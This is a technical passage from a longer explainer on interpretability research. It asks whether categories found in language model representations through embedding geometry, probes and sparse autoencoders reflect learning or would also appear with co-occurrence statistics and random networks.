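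To test whether real embeddings have this structure, Nava and Wyart sampled WordNet trees of 15 words, up to 5,000 for each of the 21 top-level words that had enough descendants. They calculated 2,048-dimensional word2vec-style embeddings directly from M*, without training a network. For each tree, they measured how much the k strongest patterns in the embeddings overlapped with the k strongest predicted by the fitted curve. Unrelated patterns would overlap by k/15 on average, or a third for k = 5. The real overlap was well above the overlap after shuffling which word had which embedding. It was also higher than in a stricter control that shuffled only the 15 embeddings within each tree.

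Nava and Wyart repeated the test on Gemma 2B, an older small model from Google that also uses 2,048 numbers per token (a word or word fragment). Its *unembeddings*, the lists of numbers with which the model scores each possible next token after its last layer, matched the prediction far better than the shuffled versions did, even though the prediction came only from Wikipedia counts and WordNet distances. When they gave Gemma single words such as "Animal" and measured the activations in its middle layer, the match was much weaker, though still better than the shuffled controls. The same was true of a small Llama model. Pair counts therefore seem to account for more of the structure in Gemma's unembeddings than in its middle-layer activations.

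### Does the hierarchy exist because it is useful?

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) explained Gemma's hierarchy by how its directions affect the words the model predicts. They started from the premise that adding an "animal" direction to the model's last representation should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of different animal words.

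Adding a vector v to the representation changes the log odds between two words by the dot product of v with the difference between their unembeddings. If v is the "animal" vector, it must leave the odds between any two animals, such as "dog" and "owl", unchanged, so all animal words must have the same dot product with v. The direction from mammals to birds must therefore be at right angles to the "animal" direction, and the vector for "bird" must be the vector for "animal" plus a part at right angles to it.

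Park and colleagues tested this on 593 groups of nouns and 364 groups of verbs from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated a vector for each group from 70% of its words, then checked it on the remaining 30%. The projections of these remaining words onto the vector, divided by its length, were close to 1, while those of random words were close to 0. They also calculated how adding the direction for a broad contrast would change the log odds for that contrast and for a narrower one.

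| Direction added | Change for the broad contrast | Change for a narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

In the first row, the odds of an animal word against a plant word rise about 170-fold. The average change between mammals and reptiles is close to zero, but the standard deviation of 1.22 means that the odds for a particular pair can easily change by a factor of three. The changes depend only on the unembeddings, so they are the same whatever text the model is reading. They show what adding a direction at the last step would do, but not whether the model uses such a direction when it writes.

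The right angles can appear without any learning. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues found them for nonsense categories made of random objects, and for animal categories in random, untrained unembeddings. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, and so are the word embeddings of an untrained transformer. Park and colleagues also rescale the unembeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, which pushes words further towards right angles. After this rescaling, even "joy" and "sadness" are nearly at right angles, though one might expect them to point in opposite directions.

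The difference between a child category and its parent can be at right angles to the parent simply because the two categories share words. Suppose that all words have unit-length vectors at right angles to one another, so that words in the same category are no more alike than any other words. Let p be the average of the N words in "animal" and c the average of the n words in "bird", all of which are also in "animal". Then p·c = 1/N and p·p = 1/N, so p·(c − p) = 0, even though the vectors contain no information about animals.

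Park and colleagues controlled for this by choosing a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's words. By the calculation above, the cosine should then be about −0.24 if the child has half as many words as the parent. It fell to around −0.2 when they shuffled the unembeddings, but stayed close to zero with the real ones. Sibling categories such as "mammal" and "bird" also had similar vectors with the real unembeddings but not with the shuffled ones. Training must therefore have produced some of the hierarchy in Gemma, though right angles alone are poor evidence of it.

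Nava and Wyart repeated the 70% test on embeddings built from their fitted co-occurrence curve, and the cosines were again close to zero. They conclude that the geometry needn't reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchies. Their result shows that pair counts are enough to produce nearly right angles, but Gemma could still have acquired them in another way. The co-occurrence explanation is largely compatible with Park and colleagues' account, since a structure that comes from word counts can still be useful for changing one concept at a time. Park and colleagues set out to describe such directions, not to explain how training produces them.

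Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by examining the departures from a right angle. If the geometry exists to keep concepts independent, these should be errors with no particular pattern. The co-occurrence model predicts small departures even without noise, so researchers could check whether Gemma's are largest for the pairs of categories where that model predicts the largest ones. They could also train models on text in which siblings appear together no more often than other words, but which still requires the model to treat them as a group. If the hierarchy survived, pair counts could not be its only source.

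Edits inside the model could also help show whether it uses a category hierarchy. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes recovering or steering a single relation, such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player, from the stronger test of whether an edit fits the wider hierarchy. For example, if an edit turns a bird into a fish, the model should still treat it as an animal but no longer as something with feathers. A model that passed such tests in many contexts would be using the hierarchy, whether or not the hierarchy came from word co-occurrence.

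### Months in a circle, years in a curve

Language models represent some groups of words as curves rather than trees. The twelve months form a circle, and historical years form an open curve. Karkada and colleagues explain both shapes by a regularity in text. How often two months appear together, for example, depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year.

The four seasons show how this produces a circle. Suppose M* has an entry of 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. These are the same three numbers as in the four-word tree, but here each word has two neighbours.

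| Pattern (spring, summer, autumn, winter) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 (second row) |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2 |

Apart from the common pattern, the two strongest patterns have equal eigenvalues. If we use them as horizontal and vertical coordinates, spring is on the right, summer at the top, autumn on the left and winter at the bottom. With twelve months, the corresponding patterns are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle per year, and they place the months around a circle in calendar order. Waves with more cycles per year have smaller eigenvalues, so they bend the circle slightly in other directions.

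The years from 1700 to 2000 don't wrap around, so their strongest pattern rises from one end of the period to the other, and the next strongest peaks in the middle. Plotted against each other, these two form an arch, and the weaker patterns add ripples. A linear probe can recover the year from the representation because a weighted sum of these patterns can approximate a straight line, and including more patterns makes the approximation closer. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal representations of a large language model. When they extended the idea to maps, the strongest patterns for 48 US states varied gradually across the country.

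They then removed every entry for a pair of months from M*, as if deleting every sentence in which two months appear together. The months, excluding "May" because it has other meanings, still formed a circle in the correct order. The circle remained because other words carry information about which months are close in the year. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Adding a few strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to restore the circle, while adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

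The circle also depends on the embeddings being too small to reproduce M* exactly. If each embedding had as many numbers as there are words, the embeddings could match the deleted entries too, and the circle would be degraded. Karkada and colleagues used 1,000 numbers for each of 25,000 words, so word2vec had to keep the patterns that many words share. The eigenvalue of the yearly cycle grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words, whereas the deleted part always has 12 × 12 = 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, the deletion hardly affects the strongest patterns.

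Shared context words make it harder to test where a category came from. Deleting every sentence that contains both "canary" and "salmon" might not stop a model from grouping them, since both would still appear near words like "animal" and "eat". An experimenter would have to disrupt co-occurrences across much of the vocabulary.

### What training adds to pair counts

A table of pair counts gives each word a single embedding, whatever sentence it appears in. "May" therefore has the same embedding in "May and June" as in "you may leave". Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the circle of months became more regular through the layers of a language model. Their theory doesn't explain this effect, which depends on context.

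To find out when a model acquires such abilities, researchers can compare *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training. The difficulty is that a direction may mean one thing at one checkpoint and something else at the next. A *crosscoder* deals with this by describing all the checkpoints with one shared dictionary. It is a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For a given piece of text, the crosscoder approximates the activation at checkpoint t as

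aₜ ≈ bₜ + f₁d₁ₜ + f₂d₂ₜ + …

Each dictionary entry, or *latent*, has one strength f shared by all checkpoints and a separate direction d for each checkpoint. The term bₜ is a constant. Training penalises the crosscoder for using many latents or long directions. If a latent doesn't help to describe a checkpoint, the length of its direction there shrinks almost to zero, so the length shows when the latent was present.

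Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied this method to the middle layers of two models from Pythia, a series of language models with public checkpoints. They used 32 checkpoints, from the untrained network to step 143,000. To check the lengths, they fitted linear probes at each checkpoint to predict whether a latent was active. The probes made fewer errors where the direction was longer (average correlation −0.87).

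Some latents were present in the untrained network. They weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then faded gradually. In the smaller model, most latents in the first two layers existed before training, which Ge and colleagues link to early layers responding to individual tokens. Random embeddings already distinguish tokens, so a latent for the token "dog" requires no learning, but a latent for animals in general has to be learned.

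Most of the other latents began to form around step 1,000. At about the same time, the latents that persisted through this point turned almost at right angles to their earlier directions. Most new latents lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. The table gives the timing for three kinds of latent that Ge and colleagues identified by fixed rules in the larger model.

| What activates the latent | When it mostly appeared |
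|---|---|
| A particular token just before the current one | Steps 1,000 to 5,000 |
| A token that has occurred earlier in the text, where the model can copy what followed it (*induction*) | Steps 10,000 to 100,000 |
| A token in a particular kind of context | Steps 10,000 to 100,000 |

Latents that the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rated as more complex also tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) similarly reports that interpretable categories appear at particular points in training and at particular model sizes.

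Before these latents formed, the model's predictions had already come to match the frequencies of single tokens and of adjacent pairs. Its error was close to the lowest possible for a model that uses only those frequencies. These frequencies cover only a token and the one right after it, whereas Nava and Wyart's co-occurrence matrix counts words up to 16 places apart, in either order. A model could learn that "the" often precedes "canary" without learning that "canary" and "bird" belong together. The broader co-occurrence patterns may well be among the things the model learns after step 1,000.

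### From particular words to grammar

In "The teachers near the desk are", the verb must agree with "teachers", although "desk" is closer to the verb. A table of word-pair counts might group "teachers" with other plural nouns, since they often appear near "are". But it can't show which noun is the subject, because the same nouns have different roles in "The desk near the teachers is".

In the smaller Pythia model, Ge and colleagues found that latents for plural nouns appeared before latents that mark phrases like "near the desk" and the ends of such phrases. Removing a few dozen of the most important latents disrupted the model's choice of verb, while keeping only a few dozen largely preserved it. The model therefore used these distinctions, which could not have been inferred from the length of a direction.

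In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) tracked the same ability, subject–verb agreement, in Pythia-1B. The model's accuracy rose from chance (about 50%) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Pythia models process about 2 million tokens per step, so most of Ge and colleagues' latents began to form within this period, at around 2 billion tokens.

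At each of three checkpoints, Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much setting each latent to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided the latent's effect at each checkpoint by the total of its effects at all three.

| What activates the latent | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
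| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

At first, the model relied mainly on particular words and fragments, and later it relied more on grammatical classes. Accuracy hardly changed between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the later shift. The numbers for the latents are shares, so even a latent with a share of 0.99 can have a small effect. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients instead of removing each latent, and they labelled the latents by judging the texts that activated them most.

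They found a similar development across languages in BLOOM-1B, a model trained on text in many languages. After 6 billion tokens, many of its important latents responded to only one language, such as one for the main verb in English. By 341 billion tokens, the languages shared more of the latents that mattered most for subject-verb agreement in number. Words from different languages seldom appear in the same passage, so these shared categories probably don't come from direct pair counts, though names, numbers and punctuation could connect the languages indirectly. The overlap grew most among languages written in the Latin alphabet. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer latents with the others, and most of those Hindi shared responded to punctuation or brackets.

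## Can a probe tell learned categories from those already there?

A probe is also trained, so it may memorise which words belong to a category whether or not the model groups them together, as the earlier example of animal and tool words showed.

A probe can score well on part-of-speech tagging largely by memorising words. This common test for probes involves labelling each word in a sentence as a singular noun, a past-tense verb and so on. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) used newspaper text with 45 labels. Giving every word its most common label was right 89.9% of the time, so a probe that scores 97% on this text is only about seven points better than a simple word list. To do better than the list, a probe has to use context. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of "walk", which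 a probe may learn to call a verb regardless of its role in the sentence. The probe would then mislabel "walk" in "a long walk", where it is a noun.

### Early comparisons with random encoders

In 2018 and 2019, several researchers compared trained language networks with random ones. They mostly used LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that was standard before transformers. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) tested ten properties of sentences, training each probe on 100,000 sentences. The table gives the percentage correct for five of these properties. All three methods start from the same trained word embeddings, and the trained LSTM had learned to translate English into German.

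| Property | Averaged embeddings | Untrained LSTM | Trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1 | 89.2 | 90.5 |
| Subject singular or plural | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.9 |
| Order of the sentence's main parts | 68.1 | 71.8 | 82.2 |
| A noun or verb replaced | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.4 |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 91.6 | 88.8 | 56.0 |

The probes for tense could not succeed by memorising main verbs, because no main verb appeared in both the training and the test sentences. But in 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb had the same tense as most of the verbs in the sentence, so an average of the word embeddings was enough to identify the tense. Training the LSTM added only 1.3 points for tense, but 10.4 points for the order of the sentence's main parts. Training also made individual words much harder to identify.

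The untrained LSTM detected replaced words as well as the trained one did, and Conneau and colleagues could only suggest that something in the architecture helped. Wieting and Kiela's random encoders scored no better than chance at detecting a replaced noun or verb, so the effect may be specific to this architecture or set-up.

Zhang and Bowman trained the probe on different numbers of labelled sentences. Their untrained LSTM had random word embeddings as well as random weights.

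| Share of labelled sentences used | Most common label for each word | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 97.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

When the probe was fitted on all the sentences, the untrained network was about three points behind. With 1% of them, it was 20 points behind and did worse than the word list. Zhang and Bowman thought the gap was smaller with more data because a probe given enough examples memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their labels. To check this, they fitted probes to identify a word's neighbours. Probes on the untrained networks did this better than probes on any trained network, so the trained networks' lead in tagging can't have come from making the neighbours easier to identify.

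They also found that the first layer was usually better than the second for part-of-speech tagging, even in untrained networks. A difference between layers can therefore come from the architecture alone.

Random networks fall further behind when the task depends more on sentence structure. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the word "was" belongs with "chef", although "store" is right next to it. Linguists draw such links as a *parse tree*, in which "chef" is one step from "was" and "store" is four steps away. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a single table of weights B that makes the squared distance

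|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|²

match the number of steps between words i and j, for every pair of words in every sentence. They then joined up the closest words to form a tree and counted the correct links.

| Method | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next one | 48.9% |
| Random LSTM on top of ELMo's word embeddings | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

ELMo is an early language model built from LSTMs, and BERT is a transformer trained to fill in missing words. BERT scores 33.6 points higher than a baseline that links neighbouring words. The random LSTM scores 10.9 points higher than the same baseline, about a third of BERT's gain.

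Even a large gain over a random network may not show that a model has learned abstract grammar. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested probes on nonsense sentences with normal grammar. The probes did worse than on ordinary text, which suggests that they had relied partly on the words' meanings. According to *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), it is still unclear whether such probes find abstract syntax or rely on other cues, such as the distance between two words in the sentence.

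### Control tasks

As described earlier, a probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a *control task*, in which each word has a fixed random label. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang compared two probes for parts of speech on ELMo's first layer:

- Linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0
- Probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

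The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random labels, so it mostly helped the probe memorise. Reducing it to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a common way of preventing memorisation by switching off random units during training, didn't help this probe.

Selectivity also changed the comparison with an untrained network. These are the results for the linear probe:

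| Representation | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random LSTM on top of ELMo's word embeddings | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe predicts parts of speech hardly more accurately from ELMo's second layer than from a random network. But words are also harder to identify from ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe must be relying on something ELMo learned in training, other than word identity.

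This is a reasonable conclusion, but selectivity can be misleading by itself. It rises by 5.4 points from the first layer to the second even though part-of-speech accuracy falls by 0.6, entirely because the random labels become harder to predict. A network could raise its selectivity just by losing information about individual words.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more basic objection. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, got 74.48% of the random labels right. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a representation can't contain the answers to a random task. A random label depends only on the word, and a representation usually contains information about which word it stands for.

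To show how much a probe can memorise, random labels also have to be assigned to words rather than to individual examples. If every example gets its own random label, memorising the training labels doesn't help with new examples, so even a very flexible probe will score at chance. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which looks for signs of reasoning and memorisation in a language model, a probe with shuffled labels was right 48.75% of the time. This suggests that no information leaked from the training examples to the test examples, but it is little evidence of how much the probe could memorise. The study also fitted a classifier to the words of the prompts, which is a better test of what can be predicted from the input alone.

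Controls work best when they target whatever the probe might exploit, which may not be word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes on activations from the step-by-step reasoning of two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predicted whether copying an activation into another run of the model would recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only an activation's position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, the real probes beat the control by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so position can't explain all of their success.

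### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it. Suppose two researchers have a network's representations of 1,000 photographs, but only one has the labels, "animal" or "tool". The proposed measure is the number of bits she has to send her colleague so that he can reconstruct the labels.

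If the two labels are equally common and she ignores the representations, she needs one bit per photograph, or 1,000 bits. But she can do better by sending the labels in blocks. After the first block, both researchers fit the same probe to the labels they now share, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave a probability of 0.9 costs −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits. One to which it gave a probability of 0.1 costs 3.3 bits. The total, called the *description length*, is

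L = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

where n₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of categories, and pᵢ is the probability given by a probe fitted to the first i blocks.

Here is a made-up comparison of a trained and an untrained network, in bits per label:

| Photographs | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
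| 201–400 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **380 bits** | **490 bits** |

The final probes are equally good, but the trained network's probe needed fewer examples to reach that level. Zhang and Bowman's experiment with 1%, 10% and 100% of the sentences had shown the same kind of difference. Voita and Titov also used a second method, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe itself. They report that the two methods agreed and gave more stable results than accuracy did.

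The weakness of description length is that it depends on the amount of data. If the researcher sent another 100,000 labels at 0.3 bits each, the totals would be 30,380 and 30,490 bits, a difference of less than 0.4%. Reporting the number of bits used for each block is therefore more informative. A short description also doesn't show that the network learned the category, since a random network on top of good word embeddings can have one too.

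### Usable information and conditional probing

As explained at the start, no layer can contain more information about a category than the input does. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure that can increase from layer to layer, because it counts only the information that a chosen family of probes V can use:

I_V(h → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | h).

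H_V(C | h) is the lowest average log loss, in bits per label, that any probe in V can achieve using the representation h. H_V(C) is the lowest average log loss without h.

In the XOR problem from earlier, for example, the two numbers contain one bit of information about the category if all four cases are equally common. A linear probe must get at least one case wrong, and confident mistakes add a large loss, so it minimizes its average loss by giving a probability of 50% every time. That loss is one bit per label, the same as without the numbers, so the usable information is zero. Adding the ReLU unit from the earlier example lets a linear probe separate the cases perfectly, which raises the usable information to one bit.

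This increase doesn't require learning. Half of all random ReLU units of the kind described earlier also make XOR solvable, so an untrained layer can create usable information. The result also depends on the family of probes, because the full bit was usable from the start for a family that includes small two-layer networks.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) extended the idea in *Conditional probing*, which measures what a representation adds to a baseline b:

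I_V(h → C | b) = H_V(C | b) − H_V(C | b, h).

The researcher fits one probe to the baseline b alone and another to b and the representation h together. Suppose that b is a word embedding and that a probe predicting parts of speech has a loss of 0.30 bits per word from b, 0.28 from h, and 0.10 from both. Then h contributes 0.20 bits that the probe couldn't get from b. Comparing b and h separately shows a difference of only 0.02 bits, because h has lost some of the information that b provides. Something similar may have happened in ELMo's second layer, where both word identity and parts of speech were harder to read than in the first. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that, after accounting for word embeddings, information about parts of speech was accessible in deeper layers than researchers had thought.

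Even an untrained LSTM would add information to a word embedding, because it mixes in the neighbouring words, and "the" before "walk" suggests a noun. To measure the effect of training, the baseline b should therefore be an untrained network's representation of the same sentence. The second probe has more inputs than the first, so with few examples it may overfit and make the representation seem less useful than it is.

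### Is the most accurate probe always the best?

Researchers usually keep probes small so that they detect only information that is easy to extract. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues objected to this in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They treat probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation and a category. Suppose the category has one bit of uncertainty and a linear probe predicts it with an average cross-entropy of 0.4 bits. The representation must then contain at least 0.6 bits of information about the category. If a larger probe lowers the cross-entropy to 0.1 bits on new examples, the representation must contain at least 0.9 bits. Both lower bounds are correct, but the second is closer to the true value, so on this view researchers should always use the best probe available.

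This is correct if the goal is to estimate mutual information. But mutual information can't show what training did, because a random network that keeps all sentences distinct already has the maximum possible. To study learning, researchers need to measure how easily a probe can extract the category, using measures such as description length and usable information.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) also replied to the objection in *An Information Theoretic View on Selecting Linguistic Probes*, defending the distinction between a representation that is rich in knowledge and a probe that learns the task. They found that control tasks and an alternative check from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues favoured much the same probes. In a later paper, *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and other colleagues recommended considering a probe's accuracy and complexity together, and using harder tasks than part-of-speech tagging.

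Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues are right that a small probe can miss a great deal. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to multiple-choice questions while it was still reasoning. A linear probe was right 31.85% of the time, only slightly better than chance. A probe that could combine activations from many tokens was right 87.98% of the time. With random labels, the same type of probe scored 28.24%. The linear probe's result alone would have suggested that the answer was almost absent. However, the random labels don't show how much of the answer the probe could have inferred from the words of the reasoning alone.

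### The dead salmon test

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses that didn't correct for the number of comparisons found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar experiment on a BERT with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged its activations over each sentence, and looked for directions that correlated with whether the review was positive. Several correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

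These two results are misleading for different reasons. About one in twenty correlations will pass that threshold by chance, so the first is an *estimation error*, which a correction for multiple comparisons would remove. The probe's accuracy may be real, since a random network keeps "awful" distinct from "wonderful", and more data would confirm it. The mistake would be to conclude from this accuracy that the network works out the sentiment of a review, which the paper calls a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim.

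To catch the second kind of mistake, the paper proposes comparing the trained network with B randomised copies and calculating

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 100 random copies, a trained network passes at the 5% level if at most four copies match it, since 5/101 is just under 0.05. The researchers tried this test on three probing tasks, using 100 copies for each.

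The sentiment test used 1,000 sentences and the ordinary, trained BERT. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. The advantage over those copies grew in the later layers, so a larger test might have found a significant difference. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies, and the effects were much smaller than when the baseline was always guessing the most common label.

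The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small language model. Here the random copies kept the trained word embeddings, and only the later layers were random. A linear probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location (an R² of about 0.45). After the random layers, R² fell to about 0.38. Probes on the final layers of the trained model outperformed those on the random copies by about 25 standard deviations.

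That figure can be large even if the advantage is small, because it is measured against the variation among the random copies. If they all score nearly the same, a small advantage will be many standard deviations. The random layers also made the locations harder to read. A network that passed its embeddings on unchanged would score 0.45, beating the random layers' 0.38 without having added anything. The trained layers should therefore be compared with the embeddings as well as with random layers.

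### Choosing a random network

Networks described as "untrained" can differ greatly between experiments. Conneau and colleagues, and Hewitt and Manning, used random LSTMs on top of trained word embeddings, while Zhang and Bowman used random embeddings too. This may partly explain why Hewitt and Liang's random network scored 96.3% on parts of speech and Zhang and Bowman's only 93.7%, though their probes and networks also differed.

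| Comparison | What it keeps from the trained network | What it means if the trained network scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Only the architecture | Training helped, but perhaps only by improving the word embeddings |
| Re-randomised network | The architecture and the typical size of the weights | The pattern of the weights matters as well as their size |
| Random layers on trained embeddings | What each word contributes by itself | The trained layers preserve or add more than random ones do |
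| One re-randomised block of layers | All the other layers | The trained weights in that block matter |
| Partly trained network | Everything learned up to that point | Later training made the category easier to read |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests applying a random rotation to the activations. The rotation mixes units together, so it is useful for testing claims about single units, such as the face-selective and number-selective units described earlier. It doesn't test whether a category is decodable, because it preserves all distances and a linear probe can undo it.

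Some recent studies of large language models use simpler controls. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) fits probes for concepts such as "democracy" to Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and compares them with probes trained on random embeddings or random labels. If the random embeddings are unrelated to the text, they lack both the information in the words themselves and anything the model learned. A gap between the real probe and this control could therefore come from either or both.

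Probing partly trained networks is practical when a model has public checkpoints. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tested seven checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B and the finished base model. At each stage, researchers altered the model's activations for one of nine sentences, keeping the place and strength of the alteration the same, and fitted a probe to predict which sentence it was. They also asked the model which sentence it was, to check whether it could report the change when a probe could detect it.

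## Do sparse autoencoders find categories the network learned?

A probe can only test a category that the researcher has already thought of. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which rewrites activations using a large dictionary of directions, needs no labels. The researcher trains it first and then looks at which inputs activate each latent. An SAE will produce a dictionary for any set of activations, including those of an untrained network, so a latent that activates only on the names of birds does not by itself show that the network learned the category "bird".

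### More features than numbers

Researchers developed SAEs to deal with *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has numbers. For example, a layer with two numbers can represent three features by giving them directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for "bird", (−0.5, 0.87) for "fish" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "flower".

If a text contains only "bird", with a strength of 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, so replacing negative values with zero leaves only "bird". If "bird" and "fish" both have a strength of 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Both features are still detectable, at half their strength. But if all three features have the same strength, they cancel out to (0, 0), as if the text contained none of them. Superposition therefore works only if the features are *sparse*,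 meaning that few are present at once.

An SAE first computes a strength for each latent from the activation h, using a table of weights W and constants b:

f = relu(Wh + b).

This part is the encoder. The decoder then approximates the activation as

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where c is a constant and each direction d has length 1. Training minimizes the average of

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The penalty λ is needed because a dictionary with more directions than numbers allows many perfect reconstructions. For example, (2, 0) is 2 × bird, but it is also 3 × bird + 1 × fish + 1 × flower. The penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the first. A common variant, *TopK*, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each input.

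Nothing in this objective refers to meaningful categories, or to what later layers do with the activations.

### Scoring latents with a language model

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to examine one by one. In *automatic interpretability scoring*, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short description, such as "names of birds". A language model then uses the description to predict which new passages activate the latent, a test called *detection*. In a variant called *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether those tokens activate the latent.

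*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found that the sparse autoencoder latents of a small language model were much easier to describe than its individual neurons. A person who rated both without knowing which was which agreed. However, a high score for a description only means that it predicts when the latent is active. A latent that activates only on the word "papers" can get a perfect score, although a latent for a single token requires no learning.

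### Random networks get similar scores

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained version of each model, the untrained version, and two re-randomised versions, one of which kept the trained embeddings. As a further control, they ran the trained model but replaced every token's embedding with random noise, so that "dog" had a different embedding each time it occurred. For each SAE, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters described and tested 100 latents.

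| Network | Interpretability score in the largest model | Variety of tokens that activate a latent |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises with depth |
| Untrained | Similar to trained | Low, with no such rise |
| Re-randomised, random embeddings | Similar to trained | Low, with no such rise |
| Re-randomised, trained embeddings | Similar to trained | Low, with no such rise |
| Trained, with noise as input | Near chance | High throughout |

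In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained one. The results were similar when Heap and colleagues gave some of the SAEs ten times as much text or changed the size of the dictionary. The noise control shows that the scoring method doesn't give every set of latents a high score. But this control is easy to beat, because with noise as input, the activations contain no information about which words are in the text, so no description could predict them.

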